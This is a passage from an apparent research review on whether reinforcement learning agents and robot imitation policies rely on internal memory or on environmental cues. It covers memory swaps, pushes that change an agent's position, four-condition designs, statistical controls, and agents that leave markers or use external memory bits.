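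Memory alone cannot explain why the standard policy's 39 percent is above the 20 percent expected from a random choice. Replacing the memory changed only 11 percent of the policy's choices, so at least 28 percent of its actions still went to the original cube. Location may be another reason, since the most common target position accounted for 29 percent of the demonstrations. A policy that preferred this position could beat chance without remembering any colour.

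Na and colleagues trace the problem to flow matching, a training method in which the network receives a demonstrated action mixed with random noise and learns to recover the action. Unless the noise is very strong, the mixture reveals which cube the demonstrator chose. With equal parts action and noise, a classifier could identify the cube with 81 percent accuracy. The network can therefore do well in training without using its memory. When the robot acts on its own, the network starts from pure noise, so it lacks this hint.

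The current observation also shows the choice as soon as the demonstrator's arm starts to move. Na and colleagues estimate that remembering the cue could improve the network's predictions in only 8 to 13 percent of training samples. Further training focused on those samples helped little. The policy then followed a replaced memory in 21 or 22 percent of cases, about the rate expected by chance.

T4CT adds a component that has to predict the action from the observation and the memory, without the noisy copy of the action. The policy then refines this prediction into a precise movement. On a physical robot, T4CT followed the replaced memory in all nine runs, while the standard policy did so in two of nine. The hint from the noisy action is specific to this kind of imitation training, so the result does not imply that agents trained by reinforcement learning fail to use their memories for the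 same reason.

### When the past repeats the present

A probe can also succeed because the past resembles the present. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Present but Not Remembered*, studied Octo, a robot policy trained by imitation that receives the previous camera image along with the current one. A probe of Octo's internal activity could explain up to 40 percent of the variation in the previous scene. The figure fell to about 2 percent when they excluded what the current image already revealed.

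Liao and Cao then replaced the activity representing the previous image with activity from another episode. This changed Octo's action more when the current image was black than when it was intact. The difference disappeared from the middle of the network onward, although the probe could still decode the previous scene there. They conclude that Octo uses past images only as a fallback when the current image is missing.

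That conclusion is too strong. At the network's first layer, the replacement changed the action by 0.356 with the current image intact and by 0.481 with it blacked out, so the past had a considerable effect in both cases. Later layers may show no difference only because the network had already passed on the relevant information.

It is unclear whether the content of the past guided Octo's action. When the current image was black, inserting activity from the correct previous image did not bring the action measurably closer to normal, but the estimate was very uncertain. In another policy, CronusVLA, inserting history from a different episode did move the action toward the one that suited that episode. Liao and Cao tested only single actions on images from ordinary demonstrations and did not let the robots continue. In those demonstrations, the previous image rarely supplies anything that the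 current one lacks, so a policy gains little by learning to use it.

### An agent trained by reinforcement learning

These robot policies all learned by imitation, whereas Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, replaced the memory of agents trained by reinforcement learning. In one task, the agent repeatedly searches the same dark room for a hidden key and then a door. It can directly access at most its last 32 steps and keeps older information in a short summary, which it rewrites every 32 steps.

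A probe could read the key's position from the agent's summary fairly well. To find out whether the agent used this information, Wang and colleagues inserted a summary from a different room. On its next attempt, the agent went first to the other room's key position far more often than it did with its own summary or a cleared one. It also reached fewer doors during the rest of the task than an agent whose summary they had cleared once, because the inserted summary sent it to the wrong place.

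In a second task, the agent watches a sequence of cards and reports how many of each kind it has seen. After the replacement, its answers matched the counts from the other sequence. When it next rewrote its summary, its answers moved partway back toward the true counts. It never saw the early cards again, and Wang and colleagues point out that its only new evidence about them was the reward for its answers.

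## Changing the environment while the agent is acting

Wang and colleagues changed their agents' memory without changing the room. The complementary test changes the cue an agent may be using without changing its memory. If an agent uses its position to record the sign it saw, moving it should make it turn the wrong way, while an agent that stores the sign in its internal state should still turn correctly.

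### Observing a position and setting it

The agents that Déletang and colleagues trained in the wide corridor nearly always walked on the side that matched the cue, so we can't tell from watching the LSTM agent whether its position or its memory guides the final turn.

Looking only at the runs in which the agent happened to be on the left (conditioning on its position) does not help, because almost all of those runs began with grass, the cue for left. The share is about 99.6 percent, based on the LSTM agent's reported frequencies.

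The informative runs would be those in which the agent saw grass but walked on the right. They made up less than 2 percent of each agent's grass runs, and they are not a fair sample. An agent may walk on the right because it misread the cue, and it will then probably finish at the wrong end wherever it keeps its memory.

Intervening means putting the agent on the right whatever it saw. Two expressions show the difference:

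P(left end | grass, on the right)
P(left end | grass, do(on the right))

The first is the probability that the agent finishes on the left in runs where it saw grass and moved to the right by itself. The second is the same probability when an experimenter puts the agent on the right. The "do" is Judea Pearl's do-operator, which replaces whatever normally determines a variable with a fixed value. Once the experimenter sets the agent's position, that position no longer depends on the cue. If the agent's final turn still depends on the cue, the information must have reached the agent through something other than its position.

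### The push to the opposite wall

When the agent was near the end of the corridor, Déletang and colleagues pushed it to the opposite wall and let it carry on. The table gives the probability of reaching the correct end, estimated from 1,000 simulated runs for each condition.

| | LSTM agent | Memoryless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, no push | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Sand, no push | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Grass, pushed to the right wall | 0.996 | 0.107 |
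| Sand, pushed to the left wall | 0.996 | 0.004 |

Without the push, the two agents' success rates differ by at most two percentage points. After the push, the LSTM agent still reaches the correct end, but the memoryless agent almost never does.

The memoryless agent does much worse than the 0.5 it would get by guessing. Besides depriving the agent of the cue, the push puts it where it would normally be after the other cue, and it then acts as it would after that cue. In this respect, the push is like giving an agent the memory from another episode. The agent has often been in that position before, so an unfamiliar observation is unlikely to have caused the failure.

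The repeated 0.996 probably means that the agent never failed. The researchers' estimates start from a uniform prior over the possible outcomes, so they are never exactly 0 or 1. If each figure came from about 250 runs, success in every run would give 251/252, or 0.996, and no successes would give 1/252, or 0.004.

The push has to come after the cue tile is out of view, because otherwise the memoryless agent could use the tile to walk back to the correct side. But if the push comes too late, even an agent that remembers the cue might not have room to return.

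Déletang and colleagues draw the lesson for AI safety that an agent that off-loads its memory can be fragile or even fail catastrophically. The experiment supports the claim of fragility, since one displacement cuts the success rate from about 98 percent to between 0 and 11 percent. Such displacements can also happen without an experimenter, as the calculation for the slippery two-lane corridor showed. How serious the weakness is depends on how often displacements happen where the agent will work.

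### Cues an agent needs only while it learns

An environmental cue may help an agent learn a task and then become unnecessary. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, Pednekar and colleagues trained an LSTM agent to mark every fourth frame of a video. The agent earns 1 point for each correct mark and loses 1 for each wrong or missed one, so a perfect score in a 20-frame episode is 5. Its actions don't affect the video, so it can't use the video to store its count. The video might still help it keep time, for example through a movement that repeats at regular intervals.

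To check this, the researchers showed the trained agent other videos. It scored 5.00 on a blank video and on one that repeated a single frame. Neither video shows how many frames have passed, so the agent must have kept time internally. Its LSTM activity rose and fell once every four frames on all the test videos.

On random frames the agent scored 4.35, which is less than one mistake per episode on average. On seven ordinary videos it scored between 4.59 and 4.99. Pednekar and colleagues suggest that the agent does slightly worse when more changes from frame to frame, but the pattern is not consistent. On the ordinary video with by far the most change, the agent scored 4.76, higher than on four of the calmer ones.

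They then trained three new agents with the same network and the same amount of training, one on a blank video, one on a single repeated frame and one on random frames. None learned the task. The original agent had evidently benefited from the video during training, even though it could later perform the task without it. The failure on random frames suggests that the changes between frames had to be coherent for the agent to learn.

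It is unclear how the video helps. Three training runs without it failed, but longer training or other settings might have succeeded. Still, the contrast shows that, as with memory, removing a cue before training and removing it afterwards can give opposite results.

An internal clock may also depend on the environment for its starting signal. In another version of the task, a red frame signaled when the agent should begin, and the strong four-frame rhythm appeared in the LSTM only after that frame.

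### Taking away the daylight

Biologists test for an internal clock by keeping an organism in constant conditions and seeing whether its daily rhythm continues. Labash, Stelzer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Adaptive Circadian Rhythms in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this test to an LSTM agent that collects food in a 5-by-5 grid. Day and night last 20 steps each. The agent observes whether it is day or night, but not how long it has been day or night. It receives a reward of 1 for each item of food and a penalty of 2.5 for each step away from home at night. Getting home takes at least four steps, so the agent has to leave the food before dark, while the daylight signal is still the same as it was at noon.

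After four normal days, the researchers fixed the signal at permanent day or permanent night for four more. Over 1,000 runs, the LSTM's average activity kept rising and falling about once every 40 steps, and the agent's trips followed the same rhythm.

An agent could solve the training task more simply by starting to count at dawn and going home after about 16 steps. But if the sun never sets, there is no second dawn to restart the count, so that agent would go home only once. Labash and colleagues therefore conclude that their agent had learned a self-sustaining rhythm.

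They attribute the rhythm entirely to the network. That may be too strong, because the agent could still see its own location. Arriving home might restart some internal count, in which case the agent's movements would help keep the rhythm going. Holding the agent in one place under constant light would test this. The rhythm always survived when the signal was fixed at day, but at some stages of training it disappeared when the signal was fixed at night.

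An agent that can keep time without daylight may still use daylight when it is there. To test this, the researchers lengthened the second day or the second night by 10 steps. On the third day the agent left the food too early, as in jet lag. It adjusted over the next two days and was synchronised with the daylight again by the sixth. Shifting the light therefore showed that it resets a clock that can also run without it, which removing the light could not have revealed.

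Labash and colleagues also interrupted constant light or darkness for one step and measured how far the rhythm shifted. Two agents with the same design, trained separately, reacted differently. One adjusted its clock in both the morning and the evening, while the other reacted mainly to missing light in the morning. Test results about how one agent uses a cue may therefore not hold for another agent trained on the same task in the same way.

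### Changing the memory and the cue together

The push showed that the LSTM agent in the corridor can disregard a misleading position. It didn't show what the agent would do if its memory failed, when it might rely on its position instead. Finding out requires four conditions, in which the experimenter changes nothing, only the cue, only the memory, or both.

The invented success rates below are for a task with two choices, so guessing succeeds 50 percent of the time. "Cue disturbed" means the cue no longer carries any information.

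| What guides the agent | Nothing changed | Cue disturbed | Memory removed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 98 | 98 | 50 | 50 |
| Cue | 98 | 50 | 98 | 50 |
| Either is enough | 98 | 98 | 98 | 50 |
| Both are necessary | 98 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Neither | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |

Redundancy, where either the memory or the cue is enough on its own, is the easiest pattern to miss. Performance doesn't drop when only the memory is removed or only the cue is disturbed, so an experimenter who ran just these two tests might conclude that the agent uses neither. Only the last column shows that the agent depends on them.

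In the opposite case, memory and the environment each hold part of the answer. Suppose an agent hears at the start whether to choose the marked or unmarked door, and later sees which door has the mark. It must combine the remembered instruction with what it sees to know where to go.

If changing both leaves performance intact, the information is reaching the agent by some other route, or the task doesn't require it.

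The loss from removing memory when the cue is disturbed, minus the loss from removing it when the cue is intact, summarises how the two sources combine. This difference is 48 − 0 = 48 points if the sources are redundant, 0 − 48 = −48 points if both are necessary, and zero if the agent relies on only one of them.

Replacing the cue with a false one, as the push does, also shows whether the agent follows its memory or the environment when the two disagree. Déletang and colleagues tested their LSTM agent with and without the push, but only with its memory intact. With its memory cleared, an agent that falls back on the nearer wall should succeed almost always when left alone and almost never when pushed. An agent that relies on memory alone should do no better than guessing in either case.

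Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, trained LSTM agents by reinforcement learning to reproduce the repeating sequence 2, 1, 1. At each step the environment either showed the current symbol or hid it. After training, the researchers changed the sequence to 2, 2, 2. In most cases the agents copied the new symbols when they could see them and played the old sequence from memory when they could not.

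Ingel and colleagues also used partial information decomposition, which divides the information that an agent's memory and environment give about its next internal state. Some comes only from the memory, some only from the environment, some from either (redundancy), and some only from the two in combination. Because the calculation uses undisturbed runs, it can't directly show which source an agent would follow if the two conflicted. But in agents that trained with the symbols mostly hidden, the amount of information that came only from memory was correlated with their success when the experimenters made a fifth of the visible symbols wrong.

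### Cups, a camera and a forgiving score

Luo and colleagues ran all four conditions on a robot policy trained by imitation. In their task, Shell Game, the robot sees which of three cups is the right one and then has to touch it. The cups are soon closed and look identical. The researchers then either left the camera on or blacked it out, and either allowed or blocked the policy's access to its stored observations. Each condition had 200 runs, and the table gives success rates in percent.

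| | Memory available | Memory blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Camera on | 94.0 | 93.5 |
| Camera blacked out | 73.5 | 69.5 |

Memory added 0.5 points with the camera on and 4.0 points without it. The 3.5-point difference is in the direction expected if memory and the camera provide overlapping information, but it is smaller than the 5.8 points the study could reliably detect.

Even with neither the camera nor the memory, the policy succeeded 69.5 percent of the time, about twice the rate expected from a single guess. The scoring helps explain this, because any touch of the correct cup counts as a success, even after the robot has touched a wrong one. In a separate test with the camera on, the robot visited the correct cup first in only about half of its successful runs, whether or not it could read its memory.

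The blackout also removed both the view that the robot needs to steer its arm and any clue that it had stored in the arm's position. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two effects. A clearer test would count only the first choice and change the suspected clue without otherwise making the task harder.

### A clock that is useless without memory

Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics*, changed a clock and a memory separately. They had added a new kind of memory to two robot policies trained by imitation, Diffusion Policy and π₀.₅. In one task, the robot has to hold a button down for 3.0 to 3.5 seconds. In another, it has to go through a passage 6 to 9 seconds after a cue briefly appears.

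With each observation, the policy receives Δ, the time since the previous one. It uses Δ to update each number in its memory:

new value = k × old value + (1 − k) × target, where k = e^(−Δ/τ)

The policy computes the target and the time constant τ from its current observation and existing memory. A longer interval makes k smaller and moves the value further towards the target.

The interval is part of the observation, so it counts as an environmental cue, but a very limited one. A memoryless agent can use a visible countdown to decide when to act, as in the Last Moment problem, but it can't use a reading of "0.1 seconds since the last image" this way, because the reading is the same after one second as after five. The policy has to add up the intervals in its memory.

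Suppose a value starts at 0 when the robot presses the button and moves towards a target of 1, with τ constant. After t seconds it reaches 1 − e^(−t/τ), however many observations have arrived. If an experimenter halves every time interval reported to the policy, the value reaches only 1 − e^(−t/(2τ)) in the same time, so it takes twice as long to reach the level at which the robot lets go. Understating the elapsed time should therefore delay the release, and overstating it should make the release earlier.

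Liang and colleagues kept the weights and the real timing of the observations fixed for both changes. In the passage task, both policies went through later with halved intervals and earlier with doubled ones, in all 50 pairs of trials. The table gives success rates in percent, with Diffusion Policy first and π₀.₅ second.

| | Button | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular observations, correct clock | 76.0 / 94.7 | 98.7 / 88.0 |
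| Irregular observations, clock halved or doubled | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Regular observations, memory intact | 88.0 / 94.0 | 97.3 / 90.0 |
| Regular observations, memory cleared once | 18.0 / 2.0 | 40.0 / 26.0 |
| Regular observations, memory cleared at every decision | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Either change alone ruins performance, as expected if the policy needs both sources. Success rates alone can't distinguish the causes of failure, because a robot that acts too early scores zero, as does one that has forgotten the cue. The direction of the change in timing shows that the policy was following the clock.

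A further comparison rules out the irregular observations as the cause. When images arrived five times a second, Diffusion Policy succeeded at the button task 94.7 percent of the time if it received the true interval of 0.2 seconds, but 0.7 percent of the time if it received a false interval of 0.1 seconds.

Liang and colleagues did not change the clock and the memory in the same run. Doing so would have added little, because changes this drastic had already reduced success to zero. Combining a clock that runs 10 percent slow with a single clearing of the memory could show how the two changes interact, especially if the researchers measured when the robot acted as well as whether it succeeded.

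### Finding the cue to change

The main objection to this kind of test is that the experimenter has to guess which cue the agent uses. Déletang and colleagues pushed their agent sideways because they suspected it was following the nearer wall. In a more complex environment, experimenters may not think of the right cue.

*Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) describes a robot policy that had to press a button as many times as a light had blinked, from one to five. More blinks took longer, and the policy had learned to infer the number from how long the blinking lasted instead of remembering the blinks. When the researchers made that period 50 steps long regardless of the number, the policy succeeded in 5 of 9 runs with five blinks, which normally take almost that long, and in 1 of 41 runs with fewer. In most of the failures, it pressed too often. Hiding the light as well left the overall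 number of successes about the same.

The study also shows that the effect of such a change is hard to predict. The policy judged duration from time stamps attached to its stored observations. The researchers recorded in advance how they expected it to react if they altered the stamps after the blinking had ended, and they were wrong. The policy succeeded at the task only 48 percent of the time, so a more capable one might not share this weakness.

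Watching the agent's path can suggest what to change in the environment. In *Neural Network Memory Architectures for Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2017), a simulated robot learned from a planning algorithm how to enter a U-shaped obstacle and, on finding a dead end, come out again. The algorithm's paths went in through the middle and came out near the edge. The network learned this pattern and used it instead of memory, steering the robot in when it was far from the walls and out when it was near them. The researchers then narrowed the obstacle so that the laser readings were the same in both directions, and the network had to remember whether the robot had already reached the end.

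A more systematic method is to train a classifier to predict the correct choice from the current observation alone, as Na and colleagues did with their robot tasks. If the classifier succeeds, the observation contains a cue, even if nobody has identified it yet. Failure doesn't rule out a cue, because the classifier may have been too weak to find it.

An experiment can also show that an agent relies on the wrong thing without showing what that thing is. In another experiment, Déletang and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the type of floor always matched the location of a reward pill. When they moved the pill independently of the floor, the agent reached it only about half the time, so it had not been going by the pill. A second agent, trained on every combination of floor and location, still found it almost every time. When the researchers then changed the floor, the first agent's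 choice followed the floor in about 99 percent of runs. They point out that identifying what an agent relies on can be much harder than noticing that something is wrong.

Researchers can start by replacing the agent's memory with one from another episode. If the agent still chooses correctly, something in its surroundings must be guiding it, and they have good reason to search for a particular cue.

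### When the change makes no difference

If moving an agent has no effect, the agent may not be using its position. Alternatively, it may have a second source of information, or the experimenter may have moved it too little or given it time to go back.

The memoryless agent makes the LSTM agent's result much more convincing. The push that left the LSTM agent unaffected ruined the memoryless agent's performance, so it evidently changed a cue that can guide an agent through this maze. Without such a comparison, called a positive control, we can't rule out that a test found no effect because it was too weak.

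Luo and colleagues also measured how strong an effect had to be for them to detect it. In the task where a robot touches a cube of a remembered colour, they added small colour-dependent errors to the robot's movements and increased them step by step. By comparing successes and failures, they could detect errors of size 0.02 but not 0.01. They could therefore miss a real influence of memory on the robot's movements if it were as small as 0.01.

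The number of runs matters too. If an agent reaches the correct end after each of 20 pushes, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After 250 pushes without a failure, the upper limit is about 1.2 percent.

For this reason, Luo and colleagues report the largest effect consistent with their data instead of saying that there was none. With the camera on in Shell Game, blocking the memory reduced performance by 0.5 points, with an upper limit of 3.65 points. The memory may therefore have been useless to the policy in that condition, or it may have improved performance by up to 3.65 points. They call two conditions equivalent only when the whole range of plausible differences falls within a margin they fixed in advance.

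## How much memory the environment can supply

How much an agent can store in its surroundings depends on how many settings it can choose between and later tell apart. A feature with n such settings holds at most log₂ n bits, so a choice between two lanes can store at most one bit. In a grid of 13 by 13 cells, an agent that recognises every cell could record about 7.4 bits by standing in the right one, but it would lose the record as soon as it moved. Marks it leaves behind can hold more, because each cell can have its own mark and the agent can move on without erasing it.

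A record in the environment helps only if the agent can see it when it has to act. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) work out what an agent must store to do well in several environments. They consider pairs of environments that share an "observational bottleneck" but require incompatible actions. This is aliasing across environments, so the agent has to keep the information that distinguishes them in its own memory.

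### Memory that designers add to the task

A designer can avoid this problem by adding a record that the agent always sees. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999) gave agents an external memory bit, similar to Bakker's notepad, that the agents could set, clear and observe. The paper compares this to tying a string around a finger.

In one task, a cart travels along a line of five locations to pick up a load, then returns to unload it. It can't see whether it is loaded, so the locations between the ends look the same in both directions. One bit of memory is enough to solve the task. The cart sets the bit at the unloading end, clears it at the loading end, and uses it to choose its direction. Over 50 runs of 1,000 trials each, two learning algorithms, Sarsa and VAPS, usually found the shortest solution, which took nine steps.

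Peshkin and colleagues added a second loading place and a penalty for picking up the wrong load. VAPS still came close to the best policy in every run, but Sarsa did not. They explain that Sarsa assigns equal blame to every choice leading to a penalty, whereas VAPS assigns more to unusual choices. With VAPS, a cart that almost always behaves well therefore unlearns less of its good behaviour after one exploratory mistake.

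Toro Icarte and colleagues found that learning to use such bits is often much harder. In their grid world, an invisible force pulls the agent down, so an attempt to move up fails nine times in ten until the agent presses a button that switches the force off. One bit could record whether the agent has pressed the button, but neither of two standard learning methods used the bit reliably.

One reason is that k bits multiply the number of possible actions by 2ᵏ. Another is that the agent can write something false. If it records that the force is off before it has pressed the button, it appears to be in a much better position than it is.

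Even a true record can mislead a learning algorithm. In another of their tasks, every state looks the same, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only by taking actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Its memory holds the last action it chose to save. Once it has learned the correct sequence, starting with action 1 is worth γ², because the reward comes two steps later. Starting with action 2 is worth nothing, but it leaves the same memory as correctly taking actions 1 and 2, when only action 3 remains. A method that looks one step ahead therefore values the wrong start at γ, which is more than γ², and abandons the correct policy.

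Toro Icarte and colleagues replaced the bits with a short list of past observations. At each step, the agent decides whether to add the current observation to the list, so the list can contain only observations it has made. In tasks with three rooms joined by a hallway, agents with a list of six observations succeeded, while agents with an LSTM did no better than chance. In two MiniGrid tasks, agents with a list of three observations succeeded in every run, while about half the LSTM runs ended with poor policies. Training with the list was also up to 9.85 times faster.

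These results show how easily the agents learned to use each kind of memory, not how much each could hold, since an LSTM can in principle store what the list stores. More external memory does not guarantee success either. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that even an idealised learner with perfect estimates can settle on an inferior policy, however many bits of external memory it has.

Designed memory also complicates ablation because it lies outside the network. Replacing an LSTM with a feedforward layer leaves it intact, so the researcher has to clear the list as well. The same applies to language-model agents such as those in *Memex(RL)*, which store full records of past interactions in an external database and decide when to retrieve them.

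### Agents that leave markers

Objects in the world can serve the same purpose as a memory bit. Chung and Choe (2011), in *Emergence of Memory in Reactive Agents Equipped With Environmental Markers*, let feedforward networks drop markers and detect them later. They evolved the networks, repeatedly selecting the better ones and varying them, rather than using reinforcement learning. In two tasks that require memory, catching balls and foraging for food, the marker-dropping networks performed adequately compared with recurrent ones.

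In the ball-catching task, two balls fall at different speeds and the agent moves left or right beneath them. By the time it catches the fast ball, the slow one is outside the range of its sensors, so it has to remember that there is a second ball and where to go. The agent's position would reveal which ball it has just caught, but its sensors detect only the balls unless a marker is added.

In *Use of External Markers by Reactive Agents as an Easier Evolutionary Route Toward Memory*, Mahato, Kaliyur and colleagues (2024) used this task to compare how readily three kinds of memory evolve. Besides markers and recurrence, they tested feedforward networks that received up to 20 sets of earlier sensor readings. They ran evolution 150 times for each design, with 200 networks per generation and up to 100 generations per run. A run succeeded if it produced an agent that caught both balls regardless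 of which was faster.

| Network | Successful runs | Average generations to success |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, with markers | 100% | 11.5 |
| Feedforward, with earlier readings (four versions) | 61–77% | 47–53 |
| Recurrent | 36% | 58.7 |

The widths of the reported confidence intervals imply that the averages include only successful runs. Nearly two thirds of the recurrent runs had not succeeded after 100 generations, so the averages understate how much longer recurrence took.

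However, the comparison also favours markers because their sensors and the control for dropping them were connected to the network from the start, while recurrent loops had to arise by mutation and the inputs for earlier readings began disconnected. Mahato and colleagues argue that this is realistic, because an animal could leave markers by excreting and detect them with senses it already has. If so, markers are the easier route for such an animal, but the result doesn't show that they are easier to use than recurrence when both are already in place. In preliminary runs where networks could have both, the successful ones relied heavily on markers and had at most one recurrent loop, but they too had started with the markers connected.

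Many of the evolved agents dropped markers almost continuously while chasing the fast ball on one side, but dropped only a few when it was on the other side. The number of markers could then show which ball the agent had already caught.

Chandrasekharan and Stewart (2004) reported in *Reactive Agents Learn to Add Epistemic Structures to the World* that agents trained by reinforcement learning can learn to mark their surroundings. Stewart and Chandrasekharan give detailed results in *Simple Agents Learning to Add Useful Structures to the World*. Ten agents shared a grid of 30 by 30 cells and had to travel from home to a target and back. Instead of moving, an agent could make its cell more "home-like" or more "target-like". These marks spread to neighbouring cells and faded with time.

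By the end of 1,000 steps, the agents needed about 150 steps for a round trip, even though they spent 58 percent of their time standing still to make marks. When trained again without the ability to make marks, they needed about 300. This is the counterpart of removing internal memory before training, because it removes the external record and leaves the internal one.

The agents had a small internal memory. One sensor recorded whether they had already reached the target, and another recorded how many steps had passed since their last mark, up to five. Learning brought no significant improvement if either sensor was missing, so the marks added to the internal memory without replacing it. Because the agents shared the grid, some of the benefit also came from marks that other agents had made.

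### Observations that guarantee an earlier one

Martin and colleagues propose a general theory of how an environment can serve as memory. They call an observation o an artifact of a different observation o′ if, whenever the agent observes o, it must have observed o′ earlier.

One example is a reader, Alice, who folds the corner of a page to mark her place so that she doesn't need to remember the page number. When she later sees the folded page, she can be certain she saw it unfolded earlier.

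The Artifact Reduction Theorem says that if a history H contains an artifact, one can delete an observation from it without losing any information about what comes next:

I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′)

Here H′ is the shortened history, Oₜ₊₁ is the next observation, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The proof splits the information in the full history into two parts:

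I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′) + I(Oₜ₊₁; Oₜ₋ₖ | H′)

The last term is the information that the deleted observation, made k steps ago, adds once the rest of the history is known. This term is zero because the artifact is still in H′ and determines the deleted observation. A history with several artifacts allows several deletions if each artifact guarantees a different observation.

The proof assumes that the artifact shows when the earlier observation occurred, but the definition requires it to show only that the observation occurred at some point. For example, Alice may not be able to tell from a folded corner how long ago she folded it. The theorem therefore needs a somewhat stronger definition than the one Martin and colleagues give.

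A greater difficulty is that an artifact may be irrelevant to what the agent needs to know. In Bakker's T-maze, the agent must pass through the corridor to reach the junction, so the junction's code is an artifact of the corridor's code, and one can delete a corridor observation from the history. But the agent needs to know which way the sign pointed, and the junction doesn't reveal that.

The definition also excludes some cues that replace internal state. In Déletang and colleagues' wide corridor, being beside the left wall is not an artifact of grass, because an agent could also walk there after seeing sand. But the memoryless agent nearly always chose correctly by following that wall. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that requiring certainty is a limitation and leave partial information to later work.

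### Measuring externalised memory

Martin and colleagues measure how much memory an environment supplies by comparing it with an "artifactless copy". The copy has the same observations, actions, rewards and possible transitions, but its probabilities differ so that no observation guarantees that a particular earlier one occurred. The change can be tiny. A cue that is right 99.9 percent of the time is no longer an artifact, although it is almost as useful as one that is always right.

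By their definition, an agent externalises memory if no agent of the same design and the same or smaller capacity does as well in the copy. In a talk in May 2026, Martin added a second condition, that some agent with greater capacity must do no better in the copy than the smaller agent does with the artifact. The experiments test this second condition. The difference between the two capacities is an upper limit on the amount of memory externalised.

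The experiments use a grid of 13 by 13 cells in which the agent has to find a goal. Each cell has its own faint pattern of black pixels, and the agent sees at most the nine cells around it. It receives a reward of 1 each time it reaches the goal, then returns to the start. In the control, the agent sees only these patterns, while in the other versions it also sees a path or a set of landmarks.

One kind of agent uses linear Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of the pixels. The table shows its total reward, which equals the number of times it reached the goal, averaged over 30 runs.

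| Visible cue | 16 weights per action | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Misleading path | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,101 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,474 | 8,510 |
| The agent's own path | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

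An agent with 16 weights per action and the shortest path in view reached the goal more than three times as often as an agent with 64 weights per action and no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the path supplied memory equivalent to up to 48 weights per action.

The number of weights also determined how much the linear agents could see. An agent with 16 weights received only a patch of 4 by 4 pixels at the centre of its own cell. Because about 10 percent of the pixels are black, one would expect roughly 31 of the 169 patches to be completely blank. Without a path, this agent therefore had little visual information as well as few weights. Deep networks allow a cleaner comparison because they always received the full view. A network with two layers of 16 units reached the goal 4,191 times with the shortest path visible, compared with 3,657 times for a three-layer network without it.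 The path therefore reduces the network size required, but by less than the results for linear agents suggest.

The misleading path heads towards the goal and then turns away, but linear agents with at least 400 weights did about as well with it as with the shortest path, so they can't simply have been following it. Random paths and landmarks helped too. Martin and colleagues take these results as evidence that the agents learned which parts of an artifact were relevant to the goal. The results could also mean that any large, distinctive shape makes cells easier to tell apart. A landmark, for example, can help an agent identify its current location without recording how it got there.

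In the experiment closest to real off-loading, the agent left a fading path as it moved. The result was significant at 256 weights, but the comparison must be with the 400-weight agent without a path, since the 576-weight one did better than the agent with the path. The 400-weight control happened to do worse than the 256-weight control. Compared with the 256-weight control, the gain is 757 visits to the goal, with a standard error of about 530. At 400 weights, the gain over an equally large control is clearer, at about three standard errors. The agent's own path therefore probably helps, but the evidence that it replaces capacity is weak. Martin said in a talk that these paths satisfy the definition only approximately.

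### Fewer weights or less internal state

Capacity here means the number of learnable weights. None of these agents has any internal state, and the task doesn't require any, because an agent that sees enough of the pattern in each cell can recognise where it is and learn which way to go. The path reduced the number of weights needed to learn a route, rather than replacing internal state. Weights belong to what Hochreiter and Schmidhuber call long-term memory.

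In the talk, Martin defends the broader interpretation by arguing that reaching a goal requires a fixed amount of capacity, which can come only from the agent or the environment. If a smaller agent reaches the same goal, the environment must have supplied the rest.

The first premise is doubtful because a visible path makes the problem easier, and an easier problem needs less capacity even if the environment stores nothing for the agent. With a path, the agent can use a few pixels to tell where to go instead of having to associate many faint patterns with the right directions. Painting the goal a bright colour would also let a smaller network succeed, but the paint would not be serving as memory.

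The source of the information also matters. The experimenters drew the shortest path because they knew the solution. The agent had not discovered that route, so the path is more like a signpost than a memory. Martin and colleagues point out that another agent could have left such a path, but it would still be a record of the other agent's past.

The agent's path records its past, but mostly earlier trips rather than the current one. With the published settings, a mark lasts about 144 steps on average, and an agent that knows the way makes several trips in that time. The path therefore shows where the agent usually goes, while the wall in the wide corridor indicates what the agent saw a moment ago.

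To test whether an agent off-loads internal state to the environment, researchers would need a fact that changes from one episode to the next, such as the direction of a sign. They could then compare how large an internal state the agent needs with and without a visible trail of its own, keeping its weights and field of view the same.

Martin and colleagues also overlook earlier evidence of reinforcement learning agents externalising memory when they say there was none. Stewart and Chandrasekharan's marking agents are one example. Deverett and colleagues' gaze agent is a stronger one because, without any internal state, it kept track of time intervals that changed from trial to trial.

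### A form of memory or a hidden weakness

Déletang and colleagues regard off-loading memory onto the environment as a risk, because one push made their memoryless agent fail, whereas Martin and colleagues think it could sometimes replace a larger network. Martin and colleagues draw on situated cognition, the view that intelligent behaviour depends on using the surroundings as well as on internal memory. Andy Clark and David Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998) is one of their main references for the idea that the environment can serve as an agent's memory.

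Martin and colleagues use three criteria from philosophical work on external memory to decide whether their paths count as memory. The record must be useful for making decisions, it must be able to change, and some process must select what is relevant. Other researchers have used the same criteria to argue that slime mould trails are a form of memory. The agent's own path arguably meets all three. The fixed paths fail the second because they do not change, and Martin and colleagues respond that the criteria may need refinement. It seems simpler to conclude that a fixed path is useful information but not the agent's memory.

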